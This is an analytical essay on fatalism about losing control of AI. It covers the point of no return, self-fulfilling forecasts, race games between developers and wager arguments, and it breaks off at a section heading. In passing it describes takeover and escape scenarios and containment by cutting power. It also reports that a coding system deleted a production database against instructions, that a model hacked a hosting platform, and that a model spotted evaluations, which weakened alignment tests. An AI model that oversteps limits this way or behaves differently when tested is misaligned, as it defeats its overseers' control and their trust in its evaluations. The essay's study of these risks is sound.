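# Fatalism about AI: what it costs to declare that control is already lost, and what it costs to admit loss too late

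## What it means to say that control of AI is already lost

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct powerful AI systems. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, traces the worry to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* and finds that current research on loss of control is almost entirely about prevention. Some people think that prevention has already failed. Whether they are right is a separate question from what happens when they say so in public. Declaring that control is lost might lead people to stop trying to keep it, or it might frighten them into trying harder. If control has been lost and nobody says so, everyone may be unprepared for what follows.

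### Control and the point of no return

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.), an expert review for policymakers, uses "loss of control" only for severe cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems must be able to undermine human oversight and tend to use that ability, and people must deploy them somewhere they can do damage with it, such as a power grid or a cloud computing platform.

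Losing control of AI can mean that regaining it would be extremely costly or that it would be impossible. In the first case, people can still regain control, perhaps by shutting down data centres or parts of the electricity supply. In the second, they have passed the point of no return, whether or not anyone noticed, and no available action would restore human control.

Control can also be lost before any AI system escapes. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, dates the loss to the day when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly. In his first example, a developer has confined a superhuman system to a test environment and does not know how to make it safe, while rivals are about to release their own. In the second, weaker systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that slowing down has become politically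 impossible. In the third, persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the danger seriously. People still hold every political office in all three examples, but Kokotajlo thinks it may already be too late to reduce the risk significantly.

A point of no return depends on the means available for turning back. Someone drifting towards a weir in a rowing boat passes that point sooner than someone with an outboard motor on the same river. For AI, the means include laws, treaties and political will. Political will changes over time, so the point can move.

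Control comes in degrees as well. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which always depends on whose control is meant and what level of goal. A delivery company does not steer its drivers' trucks, but it controls whether the parcels arrive. Similarly, a government could lose the power to switch off one AI system and still be able to feed its population. Anyone who says that control is lost should therefore say who has lost it and over what.

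### Four statements that people run together

In public debates about AI, people tend to confuse four claims: that catastrophe is likely, that it will soon be too late, that AI development cannot be stopped, and that control is already lost.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, is among the firmest believers that catastrophe is likely. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers use anything like current methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity. MIRI also holds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe, and it publishes its forecast in the hope of preventing superintelligence from being built this way.

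A warning that it will soon be too late implies that there is still time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control presents the think tank's monitoring scheme as a way to get warning signs to policymakers "before we hit the point of no return". Even people who are very alarmed can believe there is still time to act. David Krueger, an AI researcher writing in Fortune (2026), says that rogue AI is already here, but he still calls for a global shutdown of advanced AI development, which he thinks is possible if people act decisively.

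The claim that AI development cannot be stopped is about politics and economics, and even a researcher who expects safety techniques to arrive in time can believe it. It supports the claim that control is lost only if development at its present pace will also outrun the means of keeping AI in check. The computer scientist Stuart Russell comes close to that premise in Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*. He argues that an earlier transition, "much more difficult to perceive", comes before the loss of control, when the time left becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. Most of the people he talks to think this has already happened. A slowdown or a research breakthrough could still reverse it, by lengthening the time left or shortening the time needed. Calling the transition final therefore requires separate evidence that nobody can change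 either one.

To declare that control of AI is already lost is to state publicly that the point of no return has passed or that catastrophe can no longer be prevented. Some blunt statements about losing control don't go that far. In August 2026, shortly after an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, a technology executive named Eric De Grasse wrote that it might be time to admit "we have lost control of AI". According to eDiscovery Today's *Just Admit We Have Lost Control* (2026), he thinks things are so bad that "we're just waiting for a disaster to save us". If a disaster could still save us, the point of no return has not passed, so De Grasse is literally describing a failure that people might still reverse. Many readers will nonetheless take him to mean that the loss is permanent.

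Believing any of these statements, saying it and acting on it are separate steps. One person may privately think that control is gone and keep quiet to avoid discouraging colleagues. Another may announce it without quite believing it, to shock a government into acting. Someone can also believe the worst and keep working for a better outcome, as MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky urged in a 2022 post. Accepting a claim here means using it as a premise for planning, whether or not one believes it. An emergency planner, for example, can accept for the length of an exercise that control has failed. People should decide what to believe from evidence about AI and politics, but whether to say it aloud also depends on how it affects listeners, because even a true statement can do harm.

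### The idle argument

Fatalism is the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, calls the view barely coherent on the face of it, and suspects that it may simply express resignation. Ancient philosophers nonetheless had an argument about where it leads, known as the idle argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in four steps:

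1. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you consult a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you consult a doctor.
3. Either you are fated to recover or you are fated not to.
4. So it is futile to consult a doctor.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied in the third century BCE that the conclusion does not follow. Even if your recovery is fated, it may be fated to happen because you see the doctor.

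The argument that safety work is pointless because humanity will either keep control of AI or lose it has the same gap, since the work may be the reason control survives. The same logic would give anyone who thinks AI is bound to turn out well just as much reason to do nothing, though this version of the argument attracts less notice.

Chrysippus's reply defeats the idle argument, but it doesn't show that fatalism poses no problem at all for deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that it is not at all clear where exactly the argument goes wrong when the word "fated" is left out. Nor does the reply help a patient whose disease has no treatment, because that problem is medical rather than logical. A careful declaration that control is lost resembles that patient's diagnosis. It rests on claims about what the available actions can achieve, and evidence can count for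 or against them. It becomes fatalism only if the speaker moves from "nothing we do will restore control" to "nothing we do matters". The second claim doesn't follow from the first, just as an incurable patient still has reason to call a doctor for pain relief.

Here, prevention means work to keep or regain human control. Adaptation means work that helps if control is partly or wholly lost, such as emergency response and limiting damage.

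### Two ways of being wrong

Whether control is beyond recovery and whether people declare it so are separate matters, which gives four combinations. Two of them are mistakes.

| | People declare control lost | People do not declare it lost |
|---|---|---|
| People can still keep or restore control | Mistake: they give up while recovery is possible | Prevention goes on and may succeed |
| The point of no return has passed | Effort can move to adaptation | Mistake: they fight for control that is gone and prepare for nothing |

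The upper row describes a recoverable world, where effort could still keep or restore human control. Giving up there forfeits that chance, as researchers move to other fields, donors stop giving, and legislators drop bills that now look pointless. The point of no return depends on the means available, so discarding them can also bring it closer. Chin and colleagues count "giving up" at the first failed goal as a way of losing control, because an agent in control would set a new goal and try again.

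They treat stubbornness as the same kind of failure. Their example is a tourist who finds the road to the airport closed, refuses to leave the planned route, misses the flight and loses the whole holiday, when a later flight would have saved most of it. For AI, stubbornness loses whatever adaptation would have saved, and that varies enormously with the kind of loss. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish a "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage but can be contained with difficulty, from a "strict" one, which is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction. If extinction is certain, a declaration of loss would be accurate and of almost no practical use. But Gruetzemacher points out that an irreversible loss need not end in extinction. People might live on at the margins of a world they no longer run, and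 stored food and working local institutions would then help them a good deal.

The upper row of the table also includes the case in which people have already lost control but can still regain it by accepting terrible harm. Denying the loss is dangerous in that case too. In the response Gruetzemacher describes, responders first contain the system by cutting off the networks, computers or power it depends on. They then remove the threat before restoring any of these, since a hostile system might have left dormant copies of itself. A long power cut would itself endanger lives. He argues that officials are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know that food, medicine and backup power will hold out. Those supplies have to be in place beforehand, so some preparation for losing control helps people regain it.

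The table also rests on the assumption that people act as their declarations suggest, which they may not. Someone can declare control lost and keep working on prevention, or say nothing and privately stockpile supplies. A country can fund prevention and adaptation at the same time. The more common such behaviour is, the less harm either mistake does.

### Why nobody can be sure which row they are in

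Some of the disagreement is about what "loss of control" means. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues observe that this arguably describes things that already happen, such as a coding system wiping a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The definition in the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* excludes that incident because it requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will lead to false alarms, which will teach people to dismiss a real loss of control.

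Even with better definitions, loss-of-control risk would be hard to measure. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) describes assessing it as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". The worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a system might do. Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research concluded that its tests of one Claude model could not give reliable evidence of alignment, because the model so often remarked that it might be under evaluation.

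Control could also be lost without any single noticeable event. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, researchers judge that loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually, and Kokotajlo allows that a gradual loss may have begun years ago.

Two expert judgements from 2026 count against all this. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. In July, the Singapore AI Safety Institute published the view that AI capabilities were growing but remained insufficient for loss of control. These judgements deserve more weight than a columnist's alarm, though AI changes so fast that they could be out of date within months. They are also weak evidence about whether we have passed the point of no return, because people could lose the ability to change where AI development is heading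 even if no current system can escape human control. Someone could show that this point has passed only by ruling out every available action, including those nobody has thought of. Showing that it has not passed is also hard, because it requires finding an action that will work, and aligning AI with human intentions remains an open scientific problem.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

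The effects of declaring that control is lost are easier to study than whether the declaration is true. Theory can explain how a prediction might change behaviour in ways that make it come true (a self-fulfilling prophecy) or fail (a self-defeating one), but it cannot show which effect is larger in practice. Theoretical work also includes wager arguments, which recommend acting as if the world is recoverable because effort matters only if it is. In message tests, researchers show people different messages and compare their attitudes or actions afterwards. This isolates the effect of the words, but usually over a short period and with little at stake. Experiments on language models examine whether AI systems learn to misbehave from human predictions that they will.

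Surveys can show whether people who think AI is inevitable also oppose restraining it, but they seldom show which opinion came first. Historical cases have real stakes and long-term consequences, but no comparison group. The statements and plans of AI researchers and advocates can show how often anyone actually declares that control is already lost, and how much people have prepared in case such a declaration turns out to be correct.

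## Theory: how a declaration of loss could make itself true or false

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton imagines a bank that is doing well in 1932 until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings. No bank can repay everyone at once, so the withdrawals ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived.

Merton calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy, and reserves the term for predictions that are false at first. Predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit, but a student who is sure of failing an exam may worry instead of studying, and then fail. Two governments that think war is inevitable may arm against each other until they go to war. In a footnote, Merton also mentions self-defeating prophecies, which he calls "suicidal".

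By this definition, only a false declaration of loss can fulfil itself, because a true one describes a loss that has already happened. Suppose someone declares in 2026 that control is lost when it could still be recovered. People who give up because of the declaration might make it true by 2028, and it would then be hard to show that it was false when it was made. Merton writes of a "reign of error", in which the prophet cites what happened as proof of having been right all along.

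### Forecasts that come true after publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him in 1954. They distinguished private predictions, which affect nothing, from public ones, which people react to (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). If ŷ is the published prediction, people's reactions lead to an outcome y = R(ŷ), and the prediction is correct if ŷ = R(ŷ). When both numbers lie between 0 and 1 and R is continuous, meaning that a slightly different forecast never makes the outcome jump, at least one correct prediction must exist.

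A forecast can be accurate and still do harm. Suppose that 40% of AI developers will drop their safety limits next year if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing a forecast of 40% would make restraint look less common, and 50% would drop their limits. Publishing a forecast of 60% would lead exactly 60% to drop them. The 60% forecast would be correct, but because of it a fifth of all developers would drop limits they would otherwise have kept.

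Finding the correct forecast is much harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the forecaster would have to know the whole function R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. There may also be several correct predictions. "Nobody will withdraw their savings" and "everybody will" can each come true if depositors believe it, and Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem gives a forecaster no reason to prefer one to the other.

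A declaration of loss is an extreme forecast, since it puts the chance of losing control at 100%. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives two formulas for how people's reactions to a forecast might change an event's probability. Let p be the probability without a forecast and p̂ the published probability. The first formula gives a new probability of αp̂ + (1 − α)p, where α runs from 0 (the forecast changes nothing) to 1 (the new probability equals the forecast). If the real chance of losing control is 80% and α is 0.5, announcing that loss is certain raises it to 90%. The second formula moves the probability towards 50% when the forecast is extreme, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain. Under this formula, the same announcement would cut the chance of loss from 80% to 50%. Nobody has measured which formula better describes forecasts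 about AI.

### How giving up could spread

A declaration of loss might first reduce individual effort. The value of working on AI safety depends on how much difference the work makes, not on how bad the odds are. A project that cuts the chance of losing control from 95% to 94.9% achieves as much as one that cuts it from 50% to 49.9%. But someone who believes the declaration thinks their work makes no difference, and will probably stop.

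Donors and recruits also care about what other people will do, because a research field needs a certain amount of money and staff to make progress. For example, a field might have five funders. The first leaves because it believes a declaration of loss. The second stays only if all four others do, the third needs at least three others to stay, the fourth needs two and the fifth needs one. All five leave, although only the first believed the declaration.

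The funders who follow each other out are "trackers", Palacio-Vera's term for people who do what they expect others to do. His "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect everyone else to take it. If news spread that people were abandoning AI safety, more trackers would leave, but hermits would step in because they contribute when a shared good is in danger and too few others are helping. Real donors include both, so it's impossible to predict from theory alone whether a field would collapse or recover.

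There may also be a route that bypasses people, if AI systems trained on predictions of AI takeover learn to behave accordingly.

### Two developers

Suppose two companies are developing advanced AI, and each must decide whether to race ahead or hold back until it can make its system safe. The table shows the payoffs for one of them.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
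| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let q be the chance one developer gives the other of holding back. For the first developer, holding back is worth 4q on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if q is above 2/3.

At first both developers put q at 0.75. Holding back is worth 3 and racing 2.75, so both hold back. Then a respected scientist declares that control of AI is already lost. Each developer now thinks the other is more likely to race, and q falls to 0.6, though neither has learned anything new about its own technology. Holding back is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race, and each ends up with 2 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had held back.

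Suppose the scientist had instead warned that a race would probably end in disaster, and that this lowered the developers' estimate from 2 to 0.5 for what they would get if both raced. Racing would then be worth 3q + 0.5(1 − q), and holding back would be the better choice whenever q was above 1/3. Even at q = 0.6, holding back would be worth 2.4 and racing 2.

So "this is dangerous" and "this is lost" can have opposite effects on whether developers race. People often say both at once, and in this example the warning would outweigh the fall in q. But a developer who takes the declaration literally has another reason to race. If catastrophe is coming even when both hold back, mutual restraint is no longer worth 4, while racing still makes money in the meantime. Once the perceived value of mutual restraint drops below 3, with the other payoffs unchanged, racing has the higher payoff however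 much the developers trust each other.

All this depends on the payoffs. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls games like this one trust dilemmas, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, but to defect if the other defects. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defecting pays more whatever the other side does. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the two developers would be in a prisoner's dilemma and would race at any value of q, so a declaration that lowered q would change nothing.

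*The Manhattan Trap* concludes that the danger of a race between states to build superintelligence makes it a trust dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the opposing view, that racing is the best choice whatever a rival does, and objects that racing makes the rival more likely to race too. A model in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) falls between the two. Once the maximum risk of catastrophe passes about 13%, two players who always develop safely do better overall than two who never do, but unsafe development still has the higher payoff in every round. A warning can therefore persuade rivals that both would be better off with restraint and still leave each of them wanting to cheat.

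The philosopher Matthew Kopec suspects that pessimistic models have already damaged climate negotiations. Game theorists usually describe the negotiations as a tragedy of the commons, in which every country gains by polluting and all of them suffer. *Game Theory and the Self-Fulfilling Climate Tragedy* (Kopec 2016) argues that predicting that every country will break its promises makes them more likely to. Even a government that rejects the model has to plan for rivals who accept it. Kopec compares this to experiments in which students who had taken economics courses made less generous offers when dividing money, and accepted less generous ones. The comparison is suggestive at best, since less generous students may be more likely to choose economics. Kopec admits that he hasn't proved his case, and says that doing so would mean asking negotiators whether the model had changed their thinking.

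### How alarm could save the day

Alarm can make a prediction fail if listeners think the danger is serious, see something they can do about it and expect enough other people to help. MIRI hopes that its forecast of extinction will fail in this way.

It is harder to frighten a government into acting by declaring that control is already lost, because listeners who take the declaration literally have no reason to work on prevention. The shock therefore works best on people who don't fully believe the declaration and hear "lost" as "nearly lost".

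### The futility thesis

Officials may also drop restraint because they think it can't work. The economist Albert Hirschman called this kind of argument the futility thesis in his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*. *Reactionary rhetoric* quotes his definition of it as the claim that attempts at social change will fail to "make a dent". He listed it with two other standard objections, that reform will worsen the problem (perversity) and that reform will endanger something valuable (jeopardy). According to The New York Review of Books, Hirschman showed that these objections are mechanical, exaggerated and often wrong.

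Opponents of slowing AI use both the futility and perversity theses, although the two don't fit together well. If a slowdown in one country would hand the lead to more reckless developers elsewhere, then policy can affect the outcome, and a better-designed policy might improve it. Only the futility thesis gives officials a reason to stop looking for such a policy. Evidence, rather than theory, has to show whether senators lose interest in restraint after being told at hearings that AI development is inevitable.

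Hirschman's work is a reason to examine claims of futility closely, but it can't show that any particular claim is false, since some reforms do change nothing.

### Did people dismiss slowing AI too quickly?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, accuses people worried about AI of giving up on persuading others not to build dangerous AI before they had examined the option. She describes a community that had spent about fifteen years trying to design safe superhuman AI. When this proved very hard, many of them still thought that such persuasion was too ambitious to discuss. She calls this a "can't do attitude", and thinks that nobody would have started working on technical safety if they had judged it by the same standard.

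Her evidence that restraint is possible comes from other technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have mostly refrained from cloning or genetically modifying people, without any explicit agreement. These cases show that caution can hold back valuable technologies, sometimes too much. They are weaker evidence that AI can be restrained, because AI already makes money for the companies that would have to stop.

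Grace also doubts that AI development is an arms race in the game theorist's sense. In her simplest game, a player loses 1 by building weapons, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. She then adds a 50% chance that any building destroys everything, in which case each player loses 10. Each player now does best by copying the other, as in the two-developer example. Building is always the better choice if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and not building is always better above 90%. Between those figures, the better choice depends on what each player expects the other to do. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, but the example shows how a change in perceived danger could turn an arms race into a situation where restraint can last.

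She thinks even a temporary delay can be useful. An extra year would give researchers more time, and public opinion or relations between governments might change. She doesn't claim to know that any particular slowdown would work. She mainly argues that people should think about slowing down properly before ruling it out, and she is persuasive on that point.

But the pessimists may be right about coordination. Grace quotes several of them. The blogger Scott Alexander worries that the most careful companies would slow down first, leaving the reckless ones in front. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects regulation to fail because voters, politicians and businesses all like new technology. Yudkowsky argues that computer chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so within two years of one developer being able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If these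 claims about companies, voters and chips are correct, coordination would fail even if nobody said it would.

There is some evidence on the pessimists' side. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on exercises in which people simulate the development of advanced AI, reports that cooperation is a major challenge and that the best outcomes need years of trust-building and eventually treaties with verification. Kopec takes several conditions for success from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on communities that managed shared resources without a central authority. They include low-cost monitoring and slow technological change, and AI plainly fails the second. Economists have also disagreed about self-fulfilling prophecies. Several blamed them for currency crises, but Paul Krugman, quoted in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*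 (2022), thought the crises of the 1990s made a weaker case for this than some researchers had argued.

A record of failed cooperation can't show whether pessimism was accurate or self-fulfilling, because cooperation would fail in either case. One test is to change how people are treated and see whether their behaviour changes. Merton describes white trade unionists who excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Exclusion left many Black workers with few jobs besides strikebreaking, and in some industries where unions admitted them, strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared. The equivalent for AI would be to offer rivals a credible agreement and see whether they keep it, but people who are sure that an agreement would fail are unlikely to offer one.

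### When a declaration could fulfil itself

A declaration of loss can come true through its own effects only if the outcome depends on what people do. This can't happen if the point of no return has already passed, or if developers would have raced anyway. The declaration is most dangerous when restraint is only just holding, as with the two developers at q = 0.75.

The audience must also believe the speaker, and it must include people whose choices affect the outcome. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, proposes similar conditions for betting markets on elections, whose published odds might influence where donors send money and campaigns send staff. He expects the odds to affect behaviour most when they are public and credible, when a change lasts and when no rival signal contradicts it. After a presidential debate in June 2024, the odds of a Trump victory on one market jumped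 by 11 percentage points, but four hours later they were only 2 points above their starting level. After the attempt on Trump's life that July, a similar jump lasted. Nechepurenko predicts that the second jump influenced donors and journalists more, though he doesn't measure this, and he acknowledges that evidence on the effects of public forecasts is mixed. By the same reasoning, one gloomy essay about AI should matter less than a lasting consensus among well-known researchers.

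Even a developer who thinks the declaration is nonsense may race if it worries that its rival believes it. If there is a one-in-five chance that a rival who would have held back will now race, q falls from 0.75 to 0.6, which is enough to start the race. Reassuring each developer privately wouldn't help much, because each also needs to know that the other has been reassured.

Merton doubted that telling people the truth would be enough to stop a self-fulfilling prophecy, and he put more faith in institutions. An average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year in the four years around the 1929 crash. In the twelve years after the government introduced deposit insurance and other banking laws, the average was 28. Insurance doesn't explain the whole drop, since many weak banks had already failed, but it gave depositors less reason to rush to withdraw their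 money when they heard a rumour.

An AI agreement could protect a developer that holds back alone in much the same way. If inspections caught a cheating rival early enough to raise the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 2, holding back would be the better choice at any q above zero. A declaration of loss could then make the developers trust each other much less without starting a race.

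## Theory: wager arguments for acting as if recovery is still possible

Someone who mostly believes that control of AI is lost may still have a reason to keep working on prevention. The work will fail if control is already lost, but nothing else would have restored it either, and if control is not yet lost, the work might prevent the loss. According to the wager argument, they should act as if recovery is still possible. If the argument is sound, declaring that control is lost need not reduce effort, even among people who believe the declaration.

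### The formula

Let p be the probability that the world is recoverable. Let d be the amount by which some piece of work would raise the chance of a good outcome in a recoverable world, and V the value of that outcome compared with losing control. In a lost world the work achieves nothing. Its expected value, meaning the average over all the possibilities weighted by their probabilities, is therefore:

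p × d × V + (1 − p) × 0 = p × d × V

Suppose p is 0.1, d is 0.02 and V is 100, in arbitrary units. Prevention is then worth 0.2. Someone who used to put p at 0.5 would have valued it at 1, so their pessimism cuts its value to a fifth but doesn't remove it. If the work has no downside and the only alternative is to do nothing, prevention is better at any p above zero.

The argument is strongest when people are choosing between two prevention projects. Neither project achieves anything if control is already lost, so that possibility gives no reason to prefer one over the other, and a researcher can ignore it without thinking it unlikely. Similarly, a rescue team choosing between two routes into a collapsed building can plan as though someone inside is alive, since both routes are useless otherwise. But the team can't use that assumption to decide whether to leave for another building, where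 people are calling for help.

### How far the comparison with Pascal goes

In the seventeenth century, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal used similar reasoning to argue for belief in God. He thought reason could not settle whether God exists, so he asked which bet would turn out better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* describes several versions of the argument in his notes. In the first, people who bet on God gain everything if they are right, and "if you lose, you lose nothing". This version needs no probabilities, because betting on God never turns out worse than betting against. The simplest wager about AI has the same form.

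Pascal imagined an opponent replying, "I may perhaps wager too much." A religious life requires sacrifices even if there is no God, and safety work takes up years of people's careers even if control is already gone. Pascal answered that the prize was infinite. Any ordinary positive probability multiplied by infinity is still infinite, so the expected gain outweighs any finite sacrifice.

In the AI formula, V is finite rather than infinite, so the probability of recovery, p, matters a great deal. With the other numbers unchanged, prevention is worth 0.2 if p is one in ten, but only 0.000002 if p is one in a million, which is less than almost any cost.

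Finite stakes also protect the AI wager from two well-known objections to Pascal's. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way, since the argument seems to support any religion that promises an infinite reward. People also disagree about how to keep AI under control. One person may say that only a global halt can do it, and another that only winning the race can. When the stakes are finite, people can compare such plans by their chances of success and the harm they might do. The other objection is that tossing a coin to decide whether to believe in God also has infinite expected value, because half of infinity is infinity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the same is true of any action that has some chance of ending in belief, even going out for a hamburger. With finite stakes, a 50% chance of doing safety work is worth only half as much as doing it.

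Pascal also wanted his readers to take steps towards believing in God. The AI wager asks only for acceptance, so people can plan for a recoverable world while thinking that they probably don't live in one. Some philosophers, including Hájek and Jackson in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, have studied versions of Pascal's wager with finite rewards and extremely low probabilities. Those versions are much closer to the AI wager.

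### Does anything matter once control is lost?

In some games, every defeat counts the same, so a losing player should take any risk that could lead to a win. Players of the card game Magic: The Gathering call this "playing to your outs", where an out is a card that could still save them. The 2022 essay *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recommends the same attitude to people who think humanity is losing to AI. One reader objected that the worst win in a game is better than the best defeat, but that this may not be true in life. The reader added that an expensive or drastic measure might be worth taking for a 2% better chance of survival, but not for a 0.02% better chance.

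Adaptation can still help if people survive the loss of control. Suppose it is worth 0.1 in lost worlds and nothing in recoverable ones. If the probability p that control is recoverable is 0.1, adaptation has an expected value of 0.09, so prevention is the better choice, with an expected value of 0.2. If adaptation is worth 0.5 in lost worlds, its expected value is 0.45, more than twice that of prevention. Adaptation is then the better choice even though it saves only half of one per cent of the value at stake (V = 100).

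Whether adaptation can save that much depends on the kind of loss. Adaptation is worth nothing after extinction, but it could easily be worth more than 0.5 after the survivable loss that Gruetzemacher describes. The numbers also leave out supplies that would help in both kinds of world.

Trying to regain control can also do harm if control is already lost. Suppose a government responds to a dangerous AI system by cutting off the electricity for weeks. This might restore control in a recoverable world, but in a lost world it would kill people and achieve nothing. If the harm in lost worlds comes to 0.3, the expected value of the shutdown falls from 0.2 to 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.3, or −0.07, and the wager argument no longer supports it.

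### How convenient assumptions pile up

Yudkowsky is about as pessimistic as anyone in the field, yet he rejects the wager. In his 2022 post, he imagines someone with a clever scheme for saving the world who proposes to act as if it will work, on the grounds that everyone is dead if it doesn't.

His main practical objection is that people keep adding assumptions. Each time they meet another unwelcome fact, they decide that it would doom them if true, so they may as well suppose it false. He had already dramatised this habit in the 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, about a company whose trading drones are badly insecure. When Amber learns how unlikely she is to fix them, she suggests assuming that all the bad news is wrong, since she can win only if it is. Her adviser, Coral, asks whether she says this often, and Amber replies that she says it whenever victory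 starts to look unlikely enough. Coral could perhaps imagine somebody doing this once in a lifetime, but calls doing it more than once "sheer madness".

The arithmetic supports Coral. A plan might work only if AI progress slows down, a new safety technique succeeds, rival companies adopt it, governments enforce it and nobody steals the most dangerous models. If each of these has a 30% chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. Someone who accepted these assumptions one at a time would end up planning for that unlikely world.

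The combined probability is much higher if the assumptions tend to be true together. If the first has a 30% chance, and each of the others has an 80% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about 12%. A government that forces AI companies to slow down, for example, might well enforce safety rules too. But the claim that the assumptions are linked needs evidence, and Yudkowsky complains that people who reason this way usually don't even count their assumptions.

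He also expects that if humanity survives, it will be because something unexpected went well and people were clear-headed and prepared enough to take advantage of it. He argues that this lucky break is unlikely to be one that anyone had counted on. Suppose there are ten possible lucky breaks, each with a 1% chance, and at most one will happen, so p is 0.1. General preparation that raises the chance of success by 0.02 after any of the ten is worth 0.2, as before. A scheme that helps after only one of them would have to raise the chance of success by 0.2, ten times as much, to be worth the same.

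Yudkowsky's last objection is that desperate schemes tend to do harm and use up resources. He thinks the people who invent them often dismiss criticism by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise. Suppose the plan with five assumptions would raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.5 if they all held. With V at 100, the expected gain is about 0.12. But suppose the plan also antagonises governments and discredits other safety work, and so lowers the chance of success by 0.02 in all the other recoverable worlds. The expected loss is then nearly 0.2, so the plan does more harm than good.

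He also doubts that such plans are as promising as they look on paper. In a field as unfamiliar as advanced AI, he would give perhaps even odds to a plan that seemed certain to work, and no chance to one that seemed 40% likely to work. These figures are a rule of thumb with no data behind them, and the zero is surely an exaggeration. He gives a better reason to expect surprises to be bad when he draws a comparison with early rockets, which tended to explode when their designers had misunderstood something.

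### Working on one step of a plan

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* replies that Yudkowsky's objections are much weaker against people who work on one necessary part of a plan without assuming that the rest will succeed. Any plan that works will probably need several things to go right, so it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others look unlikely. The essay accepts Yudkowsky's strategy and objects mainly to his gloomy way of describing it.

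Suppose a plan works only if three independent steps all succeed, and each has a 30% chance. The plan then has a 2.7% chance of working. A researcher who raises one step's chance to 40% raises the plan's to 3.6%, a gain of 0.9 percentage points. If she assumed that the other two steps were certain to succeed, she would calculate a gain of 10 points. That inflated figure might lead her to turn down a better project or accept serious harm for this one.

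A 2026 post called *FAQ* applies this kind of reasoning to a plan that would take decades: genetically engineering human embryos to produce people clever enough to deal with the danger from AI. The post calls this an "out". The plan could come too late, because artificial general intelligence (AGI) may arrive before the children grow up, and the post expects AGI to take over the world soon after its creation. The post concedes that the plan is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years. It then considers the benefit of saving the world in year 40 instead of year 50, which is the chance that AGI arrives between those dates. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, that chance is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5%. If the yearly chance is 10%, it is about 1%.

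The post rightly multiplies by the chance that there will be time instead of assuming there will be. But the result depends heavily on the yearly chance, and at 20% a year the benefit shrinks to about a hundredth of a percentage point. All three figures also assume that the plan would work on schedule, so a full estimate would have to multiply by the probability of that too.

Readers of the 2022 essay also pointed out that Magic players can often work out which cards would save them, but nobody has a list of all the ways humanity might keep control of AI. People who think they have found the only way out may wreck other ways out that they never noticed. One reader compared this to fixing software without knowing where the bugs are, when it makes sense to tidy up the code in general. It may therefore be better to look for more outs and keep the existing ones open than to bet heavily on any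 one of them.

### Measuring progress in log odds

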